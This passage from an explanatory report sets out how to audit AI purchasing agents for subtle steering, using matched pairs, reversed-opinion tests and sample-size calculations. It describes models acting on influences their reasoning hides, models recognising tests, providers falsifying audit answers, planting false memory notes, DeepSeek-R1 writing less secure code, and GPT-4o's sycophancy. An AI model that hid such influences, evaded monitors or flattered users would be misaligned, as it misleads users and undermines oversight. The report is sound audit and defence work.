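| Choosing a software library while coding | 93% | 94% |

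Orders to hide something often turned up in the reasoning, so a monitor has a fair chance of noticing when a steerer gives the agent such an order. In everyday choices, a passing remark changed the answer in 31% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, but was much harder to catch. The purchasing agent's task is probably more like these choices than like coding. The researchers also told the monitor exactly which detail to look for, an advantage an auditor would rarely have.

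Detection got worse when the researchers gave the models an instruction that a sensible company might write, which was to base their analysis on practical factors such as price and timing. In the everyday choices, detection fell from 16% to 5%, though the models changed their answers almost as often as before. Most of the influence remained, but the models' reasoning showed much less evidence of it. If a company has given its purchasing agent a similar instruction, a list of practical reasons does not show that nothing else affected the choice.

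Detection improved when the model had to work to connect the detail to an option. Duzan and Cooper Stickland replaced a single damaging fact about a company with a chain of linked facts scattered through the prompt. Detection rose from 12% to 51% on the everyday choices that allowed this change. Most models had to write out their reasoning once the chain reached six links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 didn't have to until it reached fifteen. More capable models may therefore be able to act on more complicated influences without writing anything down.

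A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can miss an influence on its answer even when the task requires written reasoning. Bürger and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B thyroid cases that it could almost never diagnose without writing its reasoning first. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a clinical note about thyroxine influenced at least 24%, yet the model almost never cited either as a factor in its reasoning. The researchers expect a monitor to do better when the model must spend many consecutive steps on the influence itself, but they haven't tested this. They also measured only effects above 8 points, partly because a much smaller effect may only tip a close decision, which is how slight steering often works.

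Neither study's main experiments involved a preference trained into the model, and Duzan and Cooper Stickland treat that case as an open question. Taylor and colleagues report that in their pre-release tests of frontier models, many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

### What single-output checks still achieve

The checks are still worth keeping because they catch careless attempts. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) tested a checker for systems that answer from retrieved documents, using 15 tampered samples for each kind of tampering. The checker caught all 15 samples with injected instructions, 8 with contradictions, 3 with subtle changes and none with one name or other entity swapped for another. The samples are small, but the order fits the trade-off that Ye and colleagues found. An attacker may therefore do better by editing a detail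 on a page than by pasting in an instruction, which will often fail.

The checks also limit how much a steerer can gain from any one decision. A simple price rule would have stopped the agent in Bowbridge's case. Suppose the purchasing company adopts one that blocks any order costing over 2% more than the cheapest suitable quote. A steerer can still push the agent toward A, but only when A's price is within that limit, so the company never overpays by more than 2% on an order.

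The rule also makes the remaining steering easier to find. Suppose A's price is close enough in 40% of orders. To gain 3 points across all orders, the steerer needs a shift of 7.5 points within that 40%, since 0.4 × 7.5 = 3. The company knows which orders those are and can measure A's share of them separately. A steerer who wants to avoid that larger shift has to accept a gain of less than 3 points overall.

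## Choosing what to measure and what to compare it with

The company can use the price rule to choose which orders to examine, but A's share of those orders means little without something to compare it with. Before running a test, an auditor has to choose an outcome to record for each decision and a comparison that supplies the baseline rate.

### What to record

For the purchasing agent, the obvious outcome to measure is whether each order went to A. This is easy to count, and a rise in A's share of orders points to A as a possible beneficiary of steering. For a hiring agent, the auditor might record each candidate's score, and for a coding agent, the share of programs with a security flaw.

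A score can change even when the agent's choices don't, so it may reveal steering sooner than a count of choices would. But written answers need grading, usually by another language model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured how retraining had changed two small models. One grader labelled each answer as acceptable or not, and another rated it from 1 to 7. When the first grader regraded 600 answers, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Most of the noise came from the tested models, which answer differently each time, so asking more questions would have helped more than using a better grader.

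Averages can hide a shift. Kaplan's preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour, and the overall score didn't change even though two of the seven clearly did. Shifts in opposite directions also cancel out. If the purchasing agent favours A for paper and avoids it for ink, A's total share could stay at 20%. *PowerBench* (2026), a benchmark of bias in how models treat requests that would shift power, therefore reports both a signed bias, which keeps the direction, and an unsigned bias, which keeps only the size.

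The auditor also has to decide in advance how to count refusals. An agent that refuses half the tasks in one condition leaves a different set of completed tasks to compare, so it is safest to report refusals as a separate outcome.

### Right answers, past behaviour and other models

The simplest method is to compare the agent's choice with a known right answer. This would have exposed the agent that picked the most expensive quote in Bowbridge's case. It can't reveal a preference among equally good suppliers, because the agent makes no error whichever it picks. Adding a clearly best offer to each test order doesn't solve this, since agents are hardest to steer when one option is clearly best.

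A company can instead compare the agent with its own past behavior. Kaplan's method starts with a null test, in which the same model answers the same questions twice and any difference is noise. On a set of 180 questions, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Readings of an unmodified model on different servers also varied by up to about 3 points. If a company moved its purchasing agent to a new server and A's share rose from 20% to 23% on a test of that size, the rise would be weak evidence that the agent had changed.

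The agent's settings have to match too. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, the one trained on harmful advice gave acceptable answers to questions about self-interest 1.2 percentage points less often, which is within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. If the company sometimes turns reasoning off to save money, it needs to test the agent both ways.

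The larger problem with this comparison is that an agent steered from the start has no unsteered period to compare against. If it gave A 23% of orders on its first day and still does, the measured change is zero. The comparison also reflects any legitimate change since then, such as a price cut by A.

An auditor who has a reference model doesn't need records of the agent's behaviour from before any steering began. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026), a study of overcharging by AI providers, describes a test that compares a provider's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model on the auditor's own computer. The test ranks each of the provider's answers among several from the copy. If both come from the same model, every rank is equally likely. The test can reveal that the provider has altered its service, but it can't detect a preference for A in the published model itself,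 because the trusted copy has the same preference.

Using a different model as the reference avoids that problem but gives a much rougher baseline. The six models in the shopping test differed by up to 20 points even with unaltered Skills, so a 3-point gap between two models is unremarkable. Models trained on similar text may also share a preference, in which case comparing them won't reveal it.

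### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two runs of the same task that differ only in the feature under test. The auditor compares the agent with itself, on the same day and with the same settings, so there is no need for earlier runs known to be free of steering.

Changing only one feature takes some care. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested whether a patient's gender affects how urgently language models rate emergency cases. Its main comparison changed both gender and first name in 9,346 case descriptions and left the medical facts alone. Since a name can have its own effect, the researchers also ran versions that changed only the gender or only the name.

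For the purchasing agent, suppose the auditor takes 1,000 different orders and runs each twice. One of the offers carries supplier A's name in the first run and an unfamiliar supplier's name in the second. Price, delivery time, product description and position in the list stay the same. The results look like this:

| | Agent picks the offer under the other name | Agent doesn't pick it under the other name |
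|---|---|---|
| Agent picks the offer under A's name | 170 | 60 |
| Agent doesn't pick it under A's name | 30 | 740 |

The agent picked the offer 230 times under A's name and 200 times under the other name, a shift of 3 percentage points. In 910 pairs the name made no difference. In the other 90 (called discordant pairs), the choice flipped, 60 times toward A and 30 times away.

McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs. If the name had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. With b flips toward A and c flips away, the test statistic is

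(b − c) / √(b + c) = (60 − 30) / √90 ≈ 3.2.

This is the number of standard errors (the typical size of a chance difference) between the result and an even split. A split this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about twice in 1,000 audits. Some software reports the square of this number, which here is 10.

Many of the 90 flips could be noise, because the agent may choose differently when it gets exactly the same order twice. Only the imbalance between 60 and 30 is evidence about the name, so the total doesn't measure the size of the effect. Running some orders twice with A's name both times would show how many flips to expect from noise alone.

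### Why pairing saves data

Suppose the auditor had used 1,000 orders with A's name and a separate 1,000 with the other name, and had again found rates of 23% and 20%. The difference would be only about 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. The auditor would need about 3,750 orders in each group to match the evidence from the pairs.

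Separate groups need more orders because some orders suit the offer very well and others don't suit it at all, so one group may by chance contain more of the good matches. Both runs in a pair have the same order, which removes this chance difference.

Pairing helps only if the agent is fairly consistent. If its two choices in each pair were unrelated, about 338 pairs would be discordant, 184 toward A and 154 away. The shift would still be 3 points, but the statistic would be 30/√338, or about 1.6, no better than with separate groups. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, would reduce this noise, but the agent tested would then differ from the one in use.

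The pairs must also be independent. Rewording one order 20 times doesn't produce 20 independent orders, because the agent will tend to treat them alike. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question but treated the question as the unit, so 180 prompts counted as 30 questions. Small audits produce few discordant pairs. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) compared how often six models' legal verdicts flipped in a swap test, using 30 cases from each of two courts. An exact McNemar test found nominally significant differences in 7 of 30 comparisons between models, but only one remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

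Even a clear result doesn't prove steering, because the model may have learned from ordinary text that A is reliable, and a well-known name may deserve some weight. Repeating the test with several other established suppliers would show whether A gets an unusual advantage.

A null result can also be misleading. If exaggerated praise in A's product description sways the agent, swapping only the name leaves that praise in both runs, and the measured shift may be zero. The auditor has to swap the feature that might carry the influence, and the test orders have to include the trigger, if there is one.

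### DeepSeek-R1 and the word "Tibet"

CrowdStrike's 2025 test of DeepSeek-R1 used a similar design, with vulnerable code as the outcome. CrowdStrike took 50 coding tasks and added phrases irrelevant to them, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Taiwan", to the model's standing instructions. The published list has 13 named organisations, plus 12 contexts that each combine with 9 places or groups (both counts include "none" as an option), which gives 13 + 12 × 9 = 121 configurations. CrowdStrike ran each task five times in each configuration, for 30,250 runs in all.

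Each configuration therefore had 50 × 5 = 250 runs. The figure of 27.2% for an industrial control system based in Tibet corresponds to 68 vulnerable programs. If the 19% baseline also comes from a single configuration, it corresponds to 47 or 48, so the headline result is a difference of about 20 vulnerable programs.

The comparison also changed two things at once, because the baseline mentioned neither Tibet nor a control system. A better baseline is the 22.8% reported for industrial control systems, apparently with no place named. That figure comes from an earlier Washington Post report on CrowdStrike's experiment, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*.

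| Phrase added to the instructions | Vulnerable code | Number out of 250 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 47 or 48 |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% | 57 |
| Industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% | 68 |
| Industrial control system run by the Islamic State | 42.1% | Not a whole number |

If the 22.8% does come from prompts that name no place, "based in Tibet" accounts for 4.4 points (11 programs) of the 8.2-point difference. Assuming all runs are independent, chance would produce a difference of at least 8.2 points (about 2.2 standard errors) about 3% of the time, but it would produce one of at least 4.4 points (about 1.1 standard errors) about a quarter of the time.

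However, the runs are not independent, because each task appears five times. CrowdStrike used the same 50 tasks in every configuration, so the right test is on the 50 per-task differences. The result could be stronger or weaker than the simple count suggests. If 20 tasks each produced one more vulnerable program and the rest didn't change, all 20 would have moved in the same direction, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. If four tasks went from no vulnerable programs to five out of five, the total would be the same, but four tasks would all move in the same direction by chance one time in eight. CrowdStrike did not publish results by task.

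CrowdStrike also chose its headline figure from 121 configurations. If none of the phrases had any effect, about six of the 120 comparisons with the baseline would pass a 5% test by chance. A simple correction for that many comparisons requires a chance probability below about 0.04%, far lower than the 3% for this result. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects cherry-picking for this reason and notes that CrowdStrike gives no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet outside control systems.

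The 27.2% figure is therefore weak evidence on its own, but there is better evidence for some effect. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several phrases, although it gives no test statistics, and it saw similar and often stronger biases in a smaller model trained on R1's answers. The Islamic State result of 42.1% is also too large to dismiss easily. It can't come from all 250 runs, since 42.1% of 250 isn't a whole number. DeepSeek refused 61% of Islamic State requests, so the figure may describe only about 95 programs, but even then it is more than three standard errors above the 22.8%. However, the programs that remain after so many refusals may come from a different mix of tasks.

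CrowdStrike could settle much of this with data it already has. Its design includes 3,000 runs with "based in Tibet" and 3,000 with no place named, both covering the same 12 contexts and 50 tasks. Comparing the two sets task by task would isolate the effect of the word "Tibet", with far less noise.

Grading by a language model also adds some uncertainty. The model's judgment of whether code was vulnerable matched a human's on 91% of 85 samples. If its error rate were 9% on both safe and vulnerable code, every true difference would shrink by 18%, so a real gap of 10 points would look like 8.2. Such errors would make a shift harder to detect, but errors that depend on the phrase could create a false one, so the grader's input should leave out the phrase.

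gersonkroiz's forum post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes a failed attempt to repeat the finding. It tested two of the phrases and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and found no noticeable difference. But the grader in that test rated 85% of the baseline code as vulnerable, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%, so the two tests were not measuring the same thing. With 100 runs per phrase, the test would also have missed a rise of 8 percentage points more than half the time. A second attempt, which used 282 samples from another coding test and an automatic code scanner instead of a model as grader, also found no difference. These results lower confidence in CrowdStrike's finding but don't refute it.

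CrowdStrike thinks the flaws may be an unintended result of training R1 to follow party values. It calls this emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow matter changes its behaviour elsewhere, but says it lacks the information to confirm this explanation. The Post's report lists other possibilities, including deliberate sabotage and poorer training code from regions such as Tibet. Commenters on Slashdot suggested that any odd, irrelevant detail might distract the model. An auditor could test this with phrases that are just as odd but not political. The auditor would need DeepSeek's training data, or versions of the model from before and after the training on values, to tell the other explanations apart.

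### Staged prompts and live decisions

CrowdStrike staged its prompts, meaning the auditor wrote them and nobody needed the code. Staging gives the auditor full control over what changes, but it works only if the agent treats a test like real work.

Current models are good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts as one or the other. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or act differently. Kaplan found no less drift on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others.

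Evaluators still take the problem seriously. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often than an earlier model that it was being tested. Transformer reports that the independent evaluator Apollo Research concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. An accidental preference for A probably wouldn't vanish during a test, but someone steering the agent deliberately could train it to drop the preference whenever an order looks staged.

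The firm that runs the model can also interfere with an audit, even if the model does not detect the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found. Godinot and colleagues calculate that a provider can hide one percentage point of difference between two groups by changing two answers in an audit of 400 queries split evenly between them.

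The matched-pair audit is just as fragile. A provider that changed 13 of the 2,000 answers could reduce the flips toward A from 60 to 47, and the statistic would fall from 3.2 to 1.9, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Suppose the auditor can check k of the n answers independently, for example through an ordinary customer account, and the provider doesn't know which ones. If the provider changed m answers, the chance of catching at least one is

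1 − (1 − m/n)^k.

If 13 of 2,000 answers were changed, 100 random checks would have about a 48% chance of catching at least one. This assumes that an honest provider always gives the same answer. An agent that sometimes varies its choice will produce mismatches even when nobody is steering it, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of steering.

Godinot and colleagues propose that regulators make the provider answer a much larger set of questions, with encryption hiding which answers the audit will use. The provider then has to falsify many more answers to be safe. A company auditing its own agent supplier can more simply send the test orders from ordinary accounts, mix them with real orders, and keep the two test orders in each pair well apart.

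More access to the model may help too. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found that extra queries and computing power helped more with measuring a gap between two groups, while access to a model's internals helped more with catching falsified answers. Both tasks were tested on small classifiers, not on agents.

A middle way is to replay real work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. A detector classed at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with only 5.38% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

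Replays are too rough to predict an exact rate. The OpenAI team's forecasts of how often a model would misbehave were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, whereas supplier A's shift from 20% to 23% is a factor of only 1.15. An auditor can get around this by replaying both halves of a matched pair, so that most errors in the replay affect both equally. The purchasing company would take last month's orders, replace A's name in a copy of each, and run both versions. It would need the saved pages and quotes from those orders.

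Live decisions avoid the problem of staging, but they lack controls. A's share may rise because A cut its prices or because the company started buying more of what A sells. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than they changed when the next one replaced it, though updates to the standing instructions may explain part of that variation.

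As a control, the company can take a random half of its live orders and replace the suppliers' names with neutral labels, including in the product descriptions, before the agent sees the offers. It restores the names once the agent has chosen. If A's share is higher when the agent can see the names, the names affect its choice. The two halves contain different orders, so the company needs several times as many orders as it would with pairs. The comparison won't show the effect of any praise in A's description, because the agent sees that praise in both halves.

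## Testing for shifts toward the user's own opinion

Neutral labels hide the suppliers' names from the purchasing agent, but an order may still include the opinion of the employee who placed it, such as "I think A is the best choice here." Sycophancy toward such opinions is a natural experiment in slight steering, because nobody attacks the agent and each answer can look reasonable. It is easier to measure than a preference for an unknown firm, because the shift follows the user's opinion, which the tester can choose.

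Users often like replies that shift toward their own opinion. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 paper, describes experiments in which people received AI replies about personal conflicts. In one analysis, those who got sycophantic replies rated themselves 1.08 points more in the right than the comparison group, and 0.53 points less likely to repair the conflict. They also rated the replies 0.38 points higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that tracked only ratings and return visits would have preferred the sycophantic version. The experiments measured judgments and intentions rather than accuracy, since a personal conflict rarely has a right answer to check.

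### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update made GPT-4o shift toward users' own opinions. GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and one of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

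Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly.

Changes that are harmless on their own can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering answer gets the higher total once user ratings make up more than a quarter of the score. Two changes that each add 15 percentage points to that weight would pass if tested separately, but together they would make training favour flattery.

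Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked it. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

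OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

None of OpenAI's tests measured sycophancy. The A/B test measured user approval, which sycophancy can raise and which the training had also rewarded, so adding more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. OpenAI also overruled testers who were uneasy about the update. Their unease was vague evidence, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel the same about updates that turn out to be fine. Still, the company could have delayed the release and designed a test to find out what was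 bothering them.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for volunteers, more weight for hands-on testing, and better offline and A/B tests. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the GPT‑4o update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, so a company whose agent used the model would have had little warning to check for a shift.

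The system message (the model's standing instructions) may have contributed, along with training. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that OpenAI released the update prematurely, and quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said it launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI doesn't say in its account how much each cause contributed.

### The reversed-opinion test

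According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the first sycophancy benchmarks used automatically written questions and showed that larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer. Many later tests added a wrong opinion to a question with a known answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) does this with and without a claim that the user is an expert. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) first removes questions that the model can't reliably answer, so that a changed answer doesn't just reflect ignorance. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right.

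These methods need a right answer, and there isn't one when the purchasing company's five suppliers are equally good. The reversed-opinion test works without one. The auditor runs the same task in three versions, in which the user gives no opinion, favors an option, or opposes it. The facts stay the same, so any two versions form a matched pair that differs only in the user's opinion.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, score the movement between the two opinions as

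S = log₁₀[(P₊ + τ) / (P₋ + τ)].

P₊ is the share of tasks on which the model picks the option when the user favours it, P₋ is the share when the user opposes it, and τ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score is positive if the model moved toward the user's opinion, negative if it moved away, and zero if reversing the opinion did not change the overall rate.

Suppose the company runs 400 test orders in five versions:

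| Added to the order | Orders to A | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20% |
| "I think A is the best choice" | 112 | 28% |
| "I think A is not the best choice" | 60 | 15% |
| "Someone in another department thinks A is the best choice" | 100 | 25% |
| A verified record that A's last five deliveries were late | 16 | 4% |

Reversing the employee's opinion changes A's share by 13 percentage points, and S is log₁₀(0.28 / 0.15), or about 0.27. The version with no opinion is useful because just naming A might attract the agent's attention. If the unfavourable opinion had given A 24% instead of 15%, both opinions would have raised A's share above 20%, and most of the effect would have come from naming A.

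### Deference or a response to evidence

An employee's opinion can be evidence, since employees may know things about suppliers that aren't in the quotes. The fourth version in the table helps separate the agent's use of this evidence from deference to the user. A's share rises by 5 points when a third person recommends A, and by another 3 when the user recommends it instead.

This comparison comes from *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), which asked models for the probability of an outcome when given no opinion, a named third person's opinion or the user's opinion. The tasks were predicting how conversations would end, judging whether actions were moral and judging whether they were culturally acceptable. *BASIL* measured changes in log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave. The table shows the averages for three of the models.

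| Model | Change from a third person's opinion | Further change when it is the user's | Total, measured directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.398 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | −0.042 | 1.163 | 1.161 |

If the logarithms are natural, a GPT-4o mini estimate that started at 50% would rise to about 58% with the third person's opinion and just under 60% with the user's. Most of its shift therefore didn't depend on whose opinion it was. The small Llama model shifted only in response to the user's opinion, which would raise the same 50% estimate to about 76%.

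The extra movement is only a rough measure of deference. Some of it may be justified, because the opinion of a buyer who has used A for years deserves more weight than a stranger's. The models may also treat a third person's opinion as a hint about what the user thinks, as Atwell and colleagues expected, in which case the first column already includes some deference.

Their second measure checks whether a model's estimates are consistent with each other. It uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an outcome X after some evidence E:

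P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / P(E).

Suppose a model assigns X a probability of 20%, and assigns the evidence a probability of 60% if X is true and 30% if it is false. Its estimate of X after seeing the evidence should be 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24), or about 33%. If its estimate is 33% when the user gives no opinion and 45% when the user gives one, the opinion has shifted the estimate away from what the model's own probabilities imply.

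Sycophancy reduced GPT-4o mini's average error by only 0.012. But the error rose by 0.097 in cases where the model had already overreacted to the evidence and fell by 0.104 where it had underreacted. The increase was bound to happen, because raising an estimate that is already too high makes it worse. Since the two changes largely cancel out, an audit that checks only average accuracy could miss a model's shift toward its users' opinions.

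An agent could also score zero on the reversed-opinion test by ignoring everything users say. The fifth version in the purchasing table checks for this by including a record of late deliveries, which an agent that reads its evidence should respond to. Bhalla and Gligorić ran a similar check on a prompt that makes the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. The prompt brought S close to zero for most models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence. Telling models not to be sycophantic was unreliable and made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic.

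### What recent tests found

Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on three kinds of question with no agreed answer. They varied how certain the user sounded and how the user phrased the opinion.

| Question | Lowest average S | Highest average S |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person in the wrong in a personal conflict? | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.13 | Mistral Large 3, 0.52 |
| Which of two answers is better? | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.25 | Mistral Large 3, 1.35 |
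| Yes-or-no debate questions | Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.06 | Gemma 3 4B, 0.66 |

A score of 0.13 means the model chose the option about 1.3 times as often when the user favoured it, and 0.52 means about 3.3 times. Models generally shifted further toward the user's opinion when the user sounded more certain.

The highest averages need careful reading because they depend on the choice of τ. With one phrasing, Mistral scored 5.97 on comparing answers. Since τ was one millionth, this score means Mistral picked the option about 93% of the time when the user favoured it and never when the user opposed it. With a τ of 0.01, the same percentages would give a score of about 2. An auditor should report both percentages along with any ratio.

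*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models, including newer ones, on 20 everyday choices, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. Each prompt asked about one of two options, and the test covered both to cancel out the model's own preference. The table shows how often four models agreed, depending on how the user asked.

| Model | "Is Luna the better choice?" | "Luna is the better choice, right?" | "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" |
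|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 30% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 18% | 64% |

The newer models seem to resist a user who presses for agreement, but their resistance depends on the wording. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by an average of 24 points, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often after "right?" but 48 points more often after the stated preference. If a developer trained its model against one phrase, the model could pass a test that uses that phrase and still shift toward the user's opinion when the phrasing is different, so auditors should keep changing the wording.

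The wording of the neutral question also affects the measured shift. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with 24% of questions in the form above and 4% of those ending in "right?", a drop of 19 points when calculated from the unrounded rates. When the neutral question named both options, the rates were 2% and 0%, so agreement could hardly fall. When it asked "Should I go with Luna?", the rates were 59% and 8%. Comparing opinions for and against in the same wording avoids this problem.

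Parikh also ran the test on four open families of models at different stages of training. Before the final stages, which teach a model to act as an assistant, any tendency to agree more after "maybe?" than after "right?" was small enough to be chance in all four families. After those stages, all four agreed more after "maybe?", by 10 to 28 points. Ordinary training can therefore make a model's answers depend on how the user talks. However, the questions were low-stakes, and the test couldn't distinguish a "no" from a refusal to choose.

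### Agreement, warmth and real conversations

A model can also be sycophantic without endorsing a stated opinion. *ELEPHANT* (2025) defines social sycophancy as excessively protecting a user's desired self-image, for example by affirming a harmful action or avoiding a needed correction. It found that models protected this image far more often than people did, and accepted the user's framing in 90% of responses. It also found that preference datasets, which developers use to train models on people's choices between answers, implicitly reward this behaviour.

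Shifts toward the user's opinion are difficult to measure because kindness can look like flattery. *FIGS* (2026) criticises *ELEPHANT*'s scoring for treating warmth as a sign of sycophancy. In *FIGS*'s tests, deliberately cold replies passed *ELEPHANT*'s scorers, but most failed *FIGS*'s own check for appropriate validation. Comparing a model's independent judgment with its reply to the user partly avoids this problem. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) made this comparison for seven models, using personal conflicts. All seven switched from blaming the user to clearing them significantly more often than the reverse.

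*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, measured sycophancy in about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026. An automatic classifier found it in 9% of them, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't, but users may push back more in conversations that are already difficult. These rates measure behaviour that the classifier labelled excessive, and don't show what Claude would have said to a user with the opposite opinion.

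Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship conversations, and Claude Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. The test used real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. If some of those failures came from Opus 4.6, choosing those conversations would make the new model look better by comparison. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

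Reducing sycophancy can make a model too negative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, scored by another Claude model. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than earlier models, but it scored worse than Mythos 5 on "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Anthropic had reported a similar trade-off for Claude Sonnet 5 in June. A test that counts only excessive agreement would miss this change, but a signed score could show it.

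### What carries over to deliberate steering

OpenAI's experience also applies to deliberate steering. A company should test the finished agent as well as each change to it, and should measure something other than what the training rewarded. User satisfaction is a poor measure of whether an agent favours A, because employees who receive suitable goods on time have no reason to complain.

Steering in the choice of suppliers would probably take longer to detect than GPT-4o's flattery, which a user could notice in a single conversation and which hundreds of millions of people were in a position to see. If supplier A's share of 1,000 orders rises from 20% to 23%, each of the other four suppliers loses only seven or eight orders. None of them is likely to notice, and no employee sees enough orders to spot the pattern.

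The main advantage of the reversed-opinion test is that the user's opinion is in the prompt, so the auditor knows what to reverse. When the beneficiary is unknown, the auditor has no opinion to reverse, and an agent that passes every sycophancy test may still favour A.

An auditor can mistake sycophancy for steering by a supplier. In the example above, an employee's praise raises A's share by 8 points. If 37.5% of real orders contain such praise, A's overall share rises by 0.375 × 8 = 3 points, to 23%. The auditor can check for this by rerunning the orders without the employees' opinions. If A's share falls back to 20%, the agent was following its users' opinions.

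A steerer could exploit the same tendency by planting a false note in the agent's memory that the user prefers A. The agent would then defer to an opinion the user never expressed. Removing opinions from the orders wouldn't reveal this, so the auditor should also run the test once with the note removed and once with its preference reversed.

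## Working out how many decisions an audit needs

Removing a saved note, hiding a supplier's name and reversing an opinion each give the auditor two rates to compare. Chance alone will make the rates differ a little, and a small shift takes more decisions to tell apart from chance than a large one. The auditor should work out how many decisions are needed before starting, because an audit with too few will usually pass a steered agent.

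### The sample-size formula

Suppose the auditor knows that an unsteered agent gives supplier A 20% of orders and wants to detect a rise to 23%. In N independent orders, the unsteered agent's share for A varies around p0 with a standard error of √(p0(1 − p0)/N). To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the auditor sets the alarm line 1.645 standard errors above p0. A steered agent's share varies around the higher rate p1 = p0 + d, with a standard error of √(p1(1 − p1)/N). It will cross the line 80% of the time if p1 lies 0.84 of these standard errors above the line. The distance from p0 to p1 is d, so

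d = 1.645 × √(p0(1 − p0)/N) + 0.84 × √(p1(1 − p1)/N).

Solving for N gives

N = [(1.645 × √(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.84 × √(p1(1 − p1))) / d]².

*Sample sizes required*, a page in NIST's statistics handbook, derives the same formula for testing whether a factory's defect rate has risen. For supplier A, the formula gives (0.658 + 0.354)² / 0.03², or about 1,140 orders, with the alarm line just under 22%.

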